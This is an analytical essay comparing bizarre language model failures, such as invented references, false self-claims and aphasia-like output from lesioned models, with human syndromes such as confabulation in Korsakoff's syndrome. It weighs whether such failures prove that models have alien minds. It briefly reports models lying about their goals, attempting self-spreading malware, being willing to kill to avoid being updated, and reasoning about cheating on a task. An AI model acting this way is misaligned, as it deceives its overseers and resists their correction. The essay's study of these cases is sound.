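# Neurological and psychiatric syndromes as human counterparts of bizarre language model failures

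## Language models, brain emulations and clinical syndromes in brief

A language model is a neural network that engineers train first to predict text and then to act as an assistant. Current models write fluently and solve hard problems, but they also fail in ways that look inhuman. A model may invent a court case, give a false account of how it reached an answer, insist on an absurd claim about itself, or change character after a small intervention. Neurologists and psychiatrists see at least superficially similar behaviour in patients. For example, some patients describe events that never happened and believe their own account, while others deny that a paralysed arm is paralysed.

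Comparing language model failures with human syndromes raises two questions. The first is whether the strangest failures really resemble human pathology or only look similar from the outside. The second is whether a brain emulation, a running computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce that brain's behaviour, would be prone to the same disorders as a living brain. Both questions bear on the argument that bizarre failures show that language models have alien minds. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, expressed doubts about that argument in a December 2025 talk.

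### How engineers build a language model

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly so that the penalty would have been smaller, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

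Those adjustable numbers are the weights. They stay fixed once training ends and are roughly comparable to the strengths of connections in a brain. The network's activity consists of the numbers it computes from a particular input using those weights, and it is new for every token. Most current models are transformers, which pass this activity through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

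Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. This does not make it a dependable assistant, so a second stage of training follows. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on invented facts in language models, describes the usual order. Engineers first use supervised fine-tuning, training the model on curated inputs paired with the outputs they want. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers, a second model is trained to predict those judgements, and further training makes highly rated answers more probable. Some developers also train the model to follow a written specification of how it should behave, a method that *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists as constitutional training.

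Researchers disagree about what this second stage does to the network. To predict the next line of a novel or an online argument, the network has to predict what a certain kind of person would say, so pre-training gives it practice at many characters, called personas. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training draws out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On their account, a user who types a question is dealing with something like a character in a story that the network is writing.

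The standard penalty in post-training covers only the assistant's tokens and treats the user's words as context, which fits the proposal. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) argues that if the Assistant is just one persona among others, a model predicting the *user's* next word should revert to behaving much like a base model. The Assistant's preferences, such as its preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones, should then appear only where the Assistant speaks. Researchers can test this prediction, and whether the persona account holds up depends partly on such tests.

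### Changing a finished model

Engineers and researchers alter a model in several ways, and the differences matter when one looks for a human parallel.

Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any further training on a chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, so the effect persists in every later conversation. The people running it choose the examples, but the training program determines which weights change and by how much, which is one reason the results can surprise them.

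Steering changes a model's activity while it runs, without changing its weights. At a given layer, the activity for one token is a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers record the activity when the model displays a trait and when it does not, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction in that space, *v*. Adding a multiple of *v* to the activity *h*, so that the layer passes on *h* + α*v* instead of *h*, strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The effect lasts only while the researcher keeps adding or subtracting *v*.

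Anthropic's *persona vectors* are directions of this kind for character traits, and the company describes them as "loosely analogous to parts of the brain". Unlike a part of the brain, a direction runs across the whole list of numbers and has no location of its own in the network. *The Assistant Axis* applies the same method to the Assistant as a whole, subtracting the model's average activity when it plays other characters from its average activity in its default role. In several models, the resulting direction lined up with the main axis along which the characters differed.

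These directions appear to form early in pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they were present after 0.22 per cent of the pre-training of one open model, OLMo-3, and at the earliest available snapshot of another, Apertus, 1.4 per cent of the way through. Directions taken from the base models mostly still worked when researchers used them to steer the finished assistants. Post-training had changed how strongly the traits showed but had not erased the directions. The evidence covers only four traits, but it suggests that a small intervention on a finished assistant can act on directions that existed long before the model was trained to be an assistant.

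The last method is removing part of the model, which researchers call lesioning by analogy with brain damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) choose one block of weights in one layer and a severity *s* between 0 and 1, then set each weight in the block to zero with probability *s*. A severity of 0.25 therefore removes about a quarter of the weights in the block. They do not scale up the surviving weights to compensate, because they want to simulate damage.

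### What a brain emulation would be

The standard definition comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The idea is to take a particular brain, scan its structure in detail, and build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They separate this from mere simulation. Suppose a system has an internal state *x* that changes by some rule *f*, and produces its outputs from that state by a rule *g*:

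*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)),

where *I* stands for the inputs and *O* for the outputs. A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if its internal rule of change is also the same, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and very probably chaotic, so Sandberg and Bostrom settle for something softer in practice: the emulation should stay within the range of behaviour that the original might have shown under the same noise.

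By this test, a language model is not an emulation of any person, however human its prose. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a model trained on one person's diary. It could copy the diarist's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. The example assumes that the diarist is healthy. Some patients with brain damage also fill gaps in their memory with fabrications, and a faithful emulation of one of them should do the same.

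To build an emulation, researchers would first record the activity of cells in the living brain. After the subject's death, they would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope or a comparable instrument. Software would then line up the images and trace each neuron from one section to the next, and people would correct its mistakes. The result would be a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as a large grid of numbers in which the entry *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses, or contact points, from neuron *j* to neuron *i*.

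Researchers cannot tell from a count of contacts how strong each one is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily the receiving cell fires, so they must give every cell and synapse its properties. They can estimate some from molecular markers in the tissue and fit others to recordings of the living brain, but they have to guess the rest. A computer can run the model only once these properties are set. The team can then check it against recordings left out of the fitting, or connect it to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the original's.

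It remains unclear how much detail a brain emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom ranked eleven levels, from abstract processing modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. The consensus at their 2007 workshop was for levels four to six, which run from networks of spiking neurons to the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of a cell. Brain emulation assumes that below some level, finer detail no longer matters. Engineers would need to know the parts and the rules by which each part changes, but they could in principle build a working emulation without understanding how the brain as a whole produces a memory or a belief. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the largest piece of one mapped down to its synapses measures about one cubic millimetre.

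### How neurologists reason from syndromes

A syndrome is a set of signs that regularly occur together, whatever their cause. Many psychiatric syndromes have no known site of brain damage. Neurological syndromes can often be traced to damage in a particular part of the brain, and neurologists have used them since the nineteenth century to work out what the parts of a healthy brain do. Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked aphasia, the loss of language, to damage in particular regions. Patients with Broca's aphasia typically speak in short, effortful phrases and understand fairly well, while patients with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense and have trouble understanding others.

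Researchers infer what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the case of H.M., whose surgeon removed tissue deep in the temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Afterwards, H.M. could form hardly any new memories, and Brenda Milner and her colleagues concluded that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring them. Brain scans of healthy people show which regions are active during a task, but damage is stronger evidence of a region's function because it shows that performance suffers without the region.

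The basic unit of this reasoning is the single dissociation, in which a patient loses one ability and keeps another. Patient D.F. could not judge the angle of a slot well enough to line up a card with it, but when asked to push the card through as if posting a letter, she turned it correctly. Judging an angle by eye and guiding the hand by eye must therefore differ in some way. A single case leaves a loophole, since the lost ability might simply be the harder one and so the first to fail in any damaged brain. Researchers close it by looking for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who shows the reverse pattern. *Methods matter* defines this pairing as a double dissociation. (Psychiatrists use "dissociation" for something unrelated, a disruption of the normal unity of memory, identity or sense of self.)

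Locating a function in the brain is harder than establishing that two functions differ. Damage in one place disturbs distant regions that used to receive signals from it, so, as *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* warns, finding the lesion does not necessarily reveal the source of the symptoms. Cutting the fibres between two healthy regions can also produce a syndrome, because each region keeps its own abilities but loses whatever depended on the other. Natural damage also does not fall at random. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) found that the usual method, which tests the brain one small volume at a time, puts functions in the wrong place because certain areas tend to be damaged together. *From Action to Cognition* argues that the main achievement of lesion studies was to identify the separable parts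 of mental abilities rather than to map them. Those parts can be distinguished even when their locations are quite uncertain.

Some of these difficulties do not arise with language models, because an experimenter can damage exactly one block of weights, restore it, and damage the next. But removing a block puts the network into states that never occurred in training, so Roll and colleagues treat their lesions as stress tests, not as direct readings of what a part normally does.

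Two recent studies used the method to look for human syndromes in damaged models, but differed in how much they found. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), researchers identified the components most closely linked to Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in several models, then disrupted them by increasing amounts. The models' scores on a clinical aphasia test fell more systematically, and in a more aphasia-like way, than after random damage of the same size.

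Roll and colleagues ran a stricter test. They lesioned five small models of about a billion weights each, collected 112,426 outputs, and had another language model mark each one for 21 symptoms of aphasia. They scored 6,000 samples of speech from patients and healthy controls on the same scale. Every symptom appeared in the damaged models' output, and some lesions produced symptoms closer to one type of human aphasia than to others. Damage to feed-forward parts led more to vague or formulaic phrases and drift from the topic, while damage to attention parts did more harm to fluency and the sounds of words. But the number and proportions of symptoms differed greatly from those in the human samples. Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia owes much to the way human brains learn and process language, and is not simply what happens when any language system breaks.

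That conclusion is based on small models and written output. In a model with seven billion weights, removing a block from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the pattern returned only when the researchers damaged several layers at once.

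## The argument from bizarre failures and the reply from human pathology

Roll and colleagues had to damage their models before symptoms appeared. Most of the failures that critics of language models cite occurred in models that nobody had damaged, and some critics treat them as a sign of what the models are like inside. Extended to brain emulation, the argument has four steps:

1. Language models fail bizarrely in situations that are only mildly strange.
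2. A mind with human-like workings would not fail in that way.
3. Language models are therefore not human-like inside.
4. They are therefore worse carriers of human values than emulated people would be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligent AI, argue for the first three steps in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. The comparison with emulated people comes from other writers. Neurology and psychiatry are mainly relevant to the claim that a human-like mind would not fail bizarrely, which Yudkowsky and Soares mostly leave unstated.

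### The case for an alien mind

In a page of the supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that only unusual situations can distinguish a model that wants to help from one with strange drives that merely coincide with helpfulness most of the time, because both will behave well in ordinary use. They compare this with evolution, which selected prehistoric humans for passing on their genes. Humans did so reliably until they invented contraception, and birth rates then collapsed.

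Some of the cases Yudkowsky and Soares list concern misconduct. In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malicious software. In a fictional scenario devised by Anthropic, nine of ten models from several companies acted out a willingness to kill a person to avoid being updated. Other cases are just odd. An early GPT model claimed to feel hunger pangs, and xAI's Grok described a holiday with an ex-wife. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter that he was the only person it had ever loved, and argued with another user that the year was still 2022. The list also includes chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, although the same chatbots would call such behaviour harmful if asked. The book adds "glitch tokens", rare strings that set off strange output. They conclude that models are "psychologically alien" and that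 training has hidden this without removing it.

Many of these cases are single conversations that users published because they were odd, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. Researchers have found others by systematic testing. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes a school arithmetic problem about picking kiwis, with an added remark that five of them were smaller than average. The remark doesn't affect the count, yet all the models that Apple researchers tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. In people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, and these models broke that pattern. Because they were an earlier generation, the result is better evidence of an unusual kind of weakness than of what current models cannot do. The supplement's page on *The Shallowness of Current AIs* describes a parallel outside language.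 KataGo, a program that was among the best Go players in the world, had a blind spot that led to blunders no amateur would make, and engineers had still not fixed it two years after its discovery.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, that rare oddities matter because a far more capable system would have options that nobody has ever had, so extreme situations would be normal for it.

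*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* also gives an argument that does not depend on failures. In its example, an actress learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say, without becoming drunk herself. If she did become drunk, she would confuse one drunk with another and predict less accurately, so training that rewarded good prediction would push her back towards sobriety. The paper concludes that predicting many people takes different machinery from being one person.

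From this they conclude that a superintelligence with alien drives and enough power would make a world that humans would find worthless. Writers who prefer emulations usually start instead from the fact that an emulation is a copy of a human being. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* proposes simulating the growth of a nervous system instead of scanning a finished one. It expects superintelligence that starts from simulated humans to be safer, but calls the idea very speculative. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that an emulation's concern for the person it copies may be essentially the only proof that alignment is possible, that is, that an agent can be made to want what someone else wants it to want. The dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* opens with a more practical hope, that emulated safety researchers could run faster than living ones. The fourth step follows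 from the other three only when these claims are combined with the supplement's list of failures.

The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) rates the safety case for emulations as weak, partly because they are not obviously more trustworthy than other AI. Its author also expects that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would drift from the original person much as someone changes under chronic drug use, with altered emotions and personality. *A minor point about instrumental convergence* warns that scanned humans upgraded to superintelligence might also seek power in dangerous ways. Its author puts the chance that advanced AI will have alien values at no more than 85 per cent, because such AI will probably descend from something like a language model and so will at least understand human values.

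### Carlsmith's objections

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), the essay behind his talk, Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI count the bad cases and leave out the good ones. They treat the outbursts of the Bing chatbot known as Sydney as evidence that alignment is hard, but they don't treat the absence of many more Sydneys as evidence that it is easy. He allows that someone might use the bad cases only to illustrate a view held on other grounds, but argues that anyone who learns from the failures should learn from the successes too.

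Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer. On their account, both kinds of model would behave well in ordinary situations, so ordinary good behaviour cannot distinguish them. Their answer does not cover good behaviour in *unusual* situations, and Carlsmith thinks there has been a good deal of it, because fairly basic training has produced assistants that behave decently on many inputs unlike those they were trained on. How much the bizarre cases should count therefore depends on the share of unusual situations that models handle well, which we cannot calculate from a list of failures.

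Carlsmith also objects that alienness depends on how far a model's overall pattern of behaviour departs from a human one. In his view, a model is not alien just because its behaviour comes out of a tangle of separate rules of thumb, since human behaviour does too, or because those rules work differently inside the model. His example is the image classifier, a program that sorts pictures by content, which processes images in an alien way but gives fairly human-like labels. Researchers can alter a picture of a gorilla slightly so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake that no person would make. The same program may still sort ordinary photographs reliably, including photographs unlike those in its training set.

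He also observes that when current models misbehave, it is mostly for reasons a person can follow, such as finishing a task, avoiding shutdown or playing a character. A large part of the supplement's list therefore supports the claim of an alien mind much less than the oddities do, because blackmail, cheating and lying under pressure are familiar human conduct.

Carlsmith does not claim that models are human-like, and he thinks it quite plausible that their motives would turn out to be strange if anyone fully understood them. In his talk he reads out a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, in which phrases such as "they parted illusions" keep recurring. The passage may remind a neurologist of the fluent, empty speech of Wernicke's aphasia, although there are intelligible steps of reasoning between the repeated phrases. Carlsmith concludes that alien motives would be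 frightening but would not by themselves make disaster certain, because a model can be odd on some inputs without being dangerous on the ones that matter.

### Whether models learn as brains do

If the failures do not settle what models are like inside, the way models learn might. Some writers hold that language models learn much as the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does. They argue that both predict what comes next and absorb human culture, and that a network trained on human text becomes a kind of second-hand copy of the thinking behind it. Supporters also cite evidence that activity inside language models predicts a fair amount of the activity recorded in the brain's language areas while people listen or read.

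This evidence is narrower than the claim because it covers only language areas, and a person also has perception, movement, appetite and long-term memory. Shared data and a shared goal also do not guarantee a shared method. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could have both and still represent the world in a way that no human brain does.

Steven Byrnes takes nearly the opposite position in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), calling the way language models learn "profoundly disanalogous to how brains work". In pre-training, a model shown that the next letter is "a" becomes more likely to output "a" in the same context. Nothing similar happens in a person, for whom hearing a word is a sensation and saying it is a set of commands to the muscles. People do imitate each other, but Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to. Someone may try skateboarding after seeing an admired friend take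 it up, but may be put off by seeing a person they despise do the same.

To illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from imitation, Byrnes guesses at its chances of writing a hard mathematical proof. He supposes that an untrained network would write the correct proof with a probability of 10<sup>−50</sup>, that pre-training raises this to 0.1 per cent, and that later training raises it to 30 per cent. On those figures, pre-training supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95 per cent of the improvement, though Byrnes puts it at 99 per cent.

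Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly well behaved because they copy what people write. He worries more about a future AI that would learn from rewards, as he thinks brains do, but without the social instincts that lead most people to care about others. He says he does not mean brain emulations. On this view, a system can learn very differently from a brain and still pick up much of human conduct, so even if a language model's workings are alien, it does not follow that human values were poorly transmitted to it.

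### Human brains also fail bizarrely

The reply from pathology is aimed at the premise that a human-like mind would not fail bizarrely. Patients who deny a paralysis or describe events that never happened have human minds by definition, as does a previously healthy person who hallucinates after taking LSD or during a high fever. The premise is therefore false as stated.

An obvious objection is that the comparison is unfair, because the people in these examples have damaged, deprived or drugged brains, while the models on the supplement's list were working as their makers had built them. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote of even mildly strange situations, and a paralysed patient's situation is more than mildly strange. The premise could be revised to say that a mind that works like a human's does not fail bizarrely *while it is intact and its circumstances are nearly normal*. Refuting that version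 would take evidence from healthy people's behaviour rather than case reports of brain damage.

The strength of the rejoinder depends on what "intact" means for a language model. A patient's brain counts as damaged by comparison with its earlier state or with other people's brains, but a model has no healthy earlier state. A newly finished model is intact by its maker's standard, but it typically has no body and no memory of earlier conversations unless its developers add a record of them. A person in that condition would be a patient, and nobody would be surprised if they made things up. Perhaps models should therefore be compared with people who lack the same things.

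However, if a model resembles only a human mind without memory or senses, then it does not resemble a healthy one, and most people who favour emulations propose to copy healthy people. The reply can therefore weaken the claim that models are alien, but it does not show that they are as trustworthy as a healthy person.

### A worked example

Invented numbers make it easier to see how much the reply changes. Let A be the hypothesis that a model has an alien mind and H the hypothesis that its mind is human-like. Let F be a particular bizarre failure in a mildly strange situation. By Bayes' rule, observing F multiplies the odds of A against H by the ratio

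P(F | A) / P(F | H).

Suppose an alien mind and a human-like mind start out equally likely, and the failure would occur with probability 0.9 in an alien mind and 0.3 in a human-like one. The likelihood ratio is 3, so observing the failure raises the probability of an alien mind from 50 to 75 per cent. If someone reads about neurological patients and decides that human-like minds fail bizarrely more often than they had thought, they might raise the second figure to 0.6. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the same failure would raise the probability from 50 to only 60 per cent.

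Carlsmith's complaint about the good cases fits into the same calculation. If the model handles the strange situation well, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.3), or one to seven, and the probability of an alien mind falls to 12.5 per cent.

| What someone observes, starting from even odds | Probability of an alien mind if P(F given H) = 0.3 | Probability if P(F given H) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
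| One bizarre failure | 75% | 60% |
| One strange situation handled well | 12.5% | 20% |
| One of each | 30% | 27% |
| Five independent failures | 99.6% | 88% |

Even with the higher figure, each failure adds evidence against the human-like hypothesis, so a long enough list would outweigh the reply from human pathology. But the last row holds only if the failures are independent. The Bing chatbot's declaration of love and its quarrel about the date came from one system in one period and probably had common causes, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent failures would be.

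In the table, a good result is also stronger evidence than a bad one, because of the assumption that alien minds fail nine times in ten. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that assumption, since they expect an alien mind trained to seem normal to succeed most of the time. If it fails only slightly more often than a human-like mind would, neither successes nor failures are much evidence of which kind of mind it is. Their case then has to rest on failures that a human-like mind would almost never produce.

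The rejoinder about damaged brains changes the second figure instead. The value 0.6 is reasonable only if the comparison includes patients. If it includes only intact people, and their probability of showing a given failure is, say, 0.05, a single instance raises the probability of an alien mind from 50 to 95 per cent. Much therefore depends on whether the model's failure is the same as the patient's and arises for similar reasons.

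### Four tests of resemblance

Loose resemblances between AI failures and human disorders are easy to find. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, sorts 32 kinds of AI failure into groups, as a psychiatric manual does with disorders, and gives them clinical-sounding names. Watson and Hessami present the likeness to mental illness as an analogy. Such a catalogue helps people describe failures consistently, as psychiatric manuals do, but a shared name does not show that two failures have anything else in common.

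Four tests make the comparison more exact. A man who has been drinking, a woman who has had a stroke, and an actress playing a drunk may all slur their words.

Two failures match in behaviour if they look alike in detail, including what still works and how the person or model responds to a challenge. All three people slur, but the man also sways and laughs too much, and the actress can do the same if she is good. The woman may be fully alert and frustrated that nobody understands her.

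**Conditions.** The same sorts of circumstances should bring on the failure and make it worse in each case. Drinking affects the man, an interrupted blood supply affected the woman, and the actress responds to a cue. For language models, the main question is whether the failure appears in an undamaged system while its human counterpart appears only after damage.

The human syndrome and the model failure should share a mechanism, meaning that the same kind of process produces both at some stated level of description. As Carlsmith's point about levels implies, a network and a brain will never match cell for cell, so the comparison has to specify what they might share, such as a part that produces explanations without access to the causes it is explaining. People often assume a mechanism when they name a failure. When a model invents a book title, most people say that it is hallucinating, and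 critics reply that "confabulating" would be more accurate. Byrnes defends "hallucination" for base models because he reads a base model's output as its guess about the text it is observing, which makes an invented title more like a false perception than a false memory.

Remedies act on causes, so if a human failure and a model failure share a mechanism, what relieves one should relieve the other when applied in a corresponding way. Time sobers up a drunk man, while a woman with a speech disorder may need months of therapy and an actress playing a role only has to hear that the scene is over. If the same kind of correction removes a patient's false belief and a model's false claim, that is some evidence of a common mechanism, although different causes sometimes respond to the same treatment.

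A human failure and a model failure can match on some tests and not others. The lesion experiments on aphasia, for example, matched human patients on conditions, because damage caused the failures in both, but only partly on behaviour. A match on behaviour alone is the weakest evidence of similarity, and it is weaker still for language models.

### The imitation confound

A language model's training text includes psychiatric case histories, memoirs of illness, novels about madness and stories about malfunctioning robots. The *imitation confound* is the possibility that a model shows a human-like symptom only because its training text describes or contains that symptom. The model's behaviour may then closely match a patient's even though the model has no similar internal fault. Likewise, the accurate slurring of Yudkowsky and Soares's actress is not evidence that she is drunk.

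The confound is a particular problem when people ask models about themselves. The software engineer who writes as Aphyr argues that models make up stories about their own programming because people have written so many stories about the programming of fictional AIs. A model's account of its inner disturbance could have the same source. Aphyr allows that some of these accounts may still be right, but a sceptic needs other evidence.

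Imitation also complicates the argument that language models have alien minds. "I went on holiday with my ex-wife" is an ordinary sentence, and it is bizarre only because a language model produced it. Most likely, many people have written such sentences and the model imitated them. The error is applying a human autobiography to a system that has none, and it is unclear whether this is an alien trait or a misplaced human one.

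The comparison with the actress is also imperfect. She can slur through a scene and then count her change correctly, because her own thinking stays separate from her lines. What a model writes becomes part of its input, so if it writes a confused sentence in the voice of a confused character, the confusion can spread to work the user wanted done properly. A symptom that began as imitation may then have real effects, though this would not show that it has the same cause as the patient's symptom.

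Researchers can reduce the confound but not remove it. They can look for features of a syndrome that ordinary writing rarely mentions, such as which errors occur together or how performance falls as damage increases, because a model is less likely to have copied those from stories. They can alter a model's internal activity and see whether the symptom changes as it should if the proposed mechanism is correct. With enough money, they could also train a model on text with descriptions of the syndrome removed. If the symptom still appeared, imitation of those descriptions could not be the whole explanation.

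## Invented memories and invented facts

Inventing court cases or book titles is probably the most familiar language model failure. Critics of the word "hallucination" prefer "confabulation", a term from the study of memory disorders. In medicine, confabulation is a false statement, made without intent to deceive, that fills a gap in a person's memory or in their knowledge of their own reasons. Split-brain patients are known for inventing reasons, and patients with severe memory loss for inventing events.

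A confabulating patient believes the story they tell, unlike a liar, who knows it is false, or someone guessing, who knows that they do not know. A student who repeats a mistake from a textbook also believes it, but this is an ordinary error because the student's memory is sound. Hallucination is a fault of perception, such as hearing a voice in an empty room, whereas a confabulating patient may see and hear the hospital ward perfectly well and still believe it is a workplace.

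### A man who thought it was 1976

*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement. C admitted to drinking a bottle of whisky a day. His doctors diagnosed Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking.

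In August, in the early 2000s, C said that it was December 1976 and that he was 42. He named Richard Nixon as president of the United States once and Jimmy Carter another time, and thought that Margaret Thatcher was the British prime minister. These answers were wrong even for December 1976, when Nixon had already left office and Carter and Thatcher had not yet taken it. He said that his brother had emigrated, although his brother was visiting him every week. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said that he had been there for two days. He added that he had been there before on "previous projects" and had worked with chickens, weighing them and checking their quality.

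Many of his other abilities were intact. His IQ was 90, compared with an estimated 101 before the illness, and he talked fluently about a job he had held in the Air Force 35 years earlier, but he scored very poorly on tests of new learning. A scan showed marked shrinkage of the frontal lobes. Kopelman thinks this is why the confabulation was so severe and lasted so long.

Several of C's stories had once been true. He said that he had recently married a local girl, but the marriage had taken place decades before. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, regard this as the usual pattern. Most confabulations are plausible, and typically the patient mistakes a habit or a repeated event for a single recent one. Bizarre stories made up less than 5 per cent of the confabulations in the studies they review.

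Some patients also act on what they say. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was hospitalized after an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, burst near the front of her brain. She was convinced she worked at the clinic and kept leaving her therapy sessions to see her patients. Schnider separates this form from wrong items in a memory test, false answers in conversation and fantastic tales because he thinks they have different causes. False answers in conversation are the form doctors report most often.

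### What goes wrong in the brain

Memory loss alone does not make people invent memories. Another of Kopelman's patients, a 47-year-old secretary, confabulated profusely when she entered hospital but stopped within about a month. After three months without alcohol, her IQ was 115 but her memory score was still below 50, on a scale where 100 is average. Most theories therefore include a second fault, in whatever checks a memory before the person speaks or acts on it.

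Schnider proposes that confabulation results from the failure of a filter that suppresses memories irrelevant to the present. He tested this by showing people a long series of pictures and asking them to point out any that had already appeared in it. In the first run, a feeling of familiarity is enough. The second run uses the same pictures, so all of them feel familiar, and people have to sense whether a picture has already appeared in this run or only in the first. Healthy people find this easy. Amnesic patients who did not confabulate kept up their performance over repeated runs, while patients who acted on their confabulations wrongly identified many more pictures as repeats. When patients recovered on this task, they also stopped confabulating and knew again where they were.

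The filter seems to depend on the rear part of the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes. Electrical recordings from healthy people suggest that it acts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory becomes active, before the person has recognised what the memory is. Schnider thinks it evolved from an old ability that lets animals stop expecting a reward that no longer comes. That would fit the psychiatrist, who kept going to look for her patients although she never found any waiting. Schnider's theory does not cover every confabulation, however. Few of the patients who give false answers in conversation fail his test, and most people with the typical damage never develop a lasting confusion of this kind.

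Another explanation is that people confabulate because they fail to track where a memory came from, including when it was formed and whether they saw the event, heard about it or only imagined it. This fits C's misdated marriage well. Schnider replies that laboratory tests of this ability require slow, deliberate effort and have not distinguished confabulating patients from others.

A third account, described in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026), attributes invented memories to the failure of a kind of editor that compares what memory returns with other memories, with what the person has already said and with the task at hand. If it fails, the patient says whatever comes to mind first. Schnider found that checking a memory's content and checking its relation to the present produce different electrical signals in the brain, but he accepts that both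 may fail in some patients. He also accepts that embarrassment at not knowing explains some false answers in conversation, but not those that patients act on.

The three theories differ on what the check does, but in each, the brain keeps producing plausible material after losing some means of rejecting it.

### Packages and references that do not exist

Language models sometimes recommend software packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers install by name, that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five recent models did this, using about 40,000 responses from each. Invented names made up 3.63 per cent of all package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate, and 5.02 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. The best model in an earlier study of 2024 systems had a rate of 3.59 per cent, so the best rate had not improved in two years.

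Models invent academic references much more often than package names. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gives the share of fabricated references for ten models, from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The audit accepted a reference only if it scored at least 80 on a verification check, so some of the rejected references may exist. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the most references but the fewest package names, so no single figure describes how prone a model is to invention. Neither study covers the most powerful models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

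How readily a model answers also affects these rates. GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of the packages it mentioned, but it refused 31.5 per cent of the requests, and only 2.15 per cent of its responses contained an invented package, the lowest share of the five models. Similarly, the two GPT-5 models with the lowest rates of fabricated references supplied far fewer references than the others in reply to the same prompts.

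### Hallucination or confabulation?

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, objected to the word "hallucination" because it refers to a sensory experience, and they saw no evidence that language models have such experiences. A model that makes up a reference "is not 'seeing' something that is not there". They preferred "confabulation", which implies neither perception nor consciousness. Confabulation is common after damage to the right half of the brain, which leaves the more literal and overconfident left half in charge. They compared a language model to that left half and human supervision to the missing right half. They offered this as a metaphor, and no experiment supports it as a claim about how models work.

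Soon after the word "confabulation" was applied to models, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) defended the behaviour itself in *Confabulation*. They argued that people habitually fill out incomplete information with a coherent story, and that the same habit may be useful in a model. They scored text from three collections of dialogue for how much it resembled a story, and in all three the invented replies scored higher on average than the accurate ones. The result is limited evidence about models, because the difference was large in only two collections, one with replies written by people and the other with replies from both people and older models. In the third, where ChatGPT had written the invented replies, the difference was small, 0.655 against 0.638.

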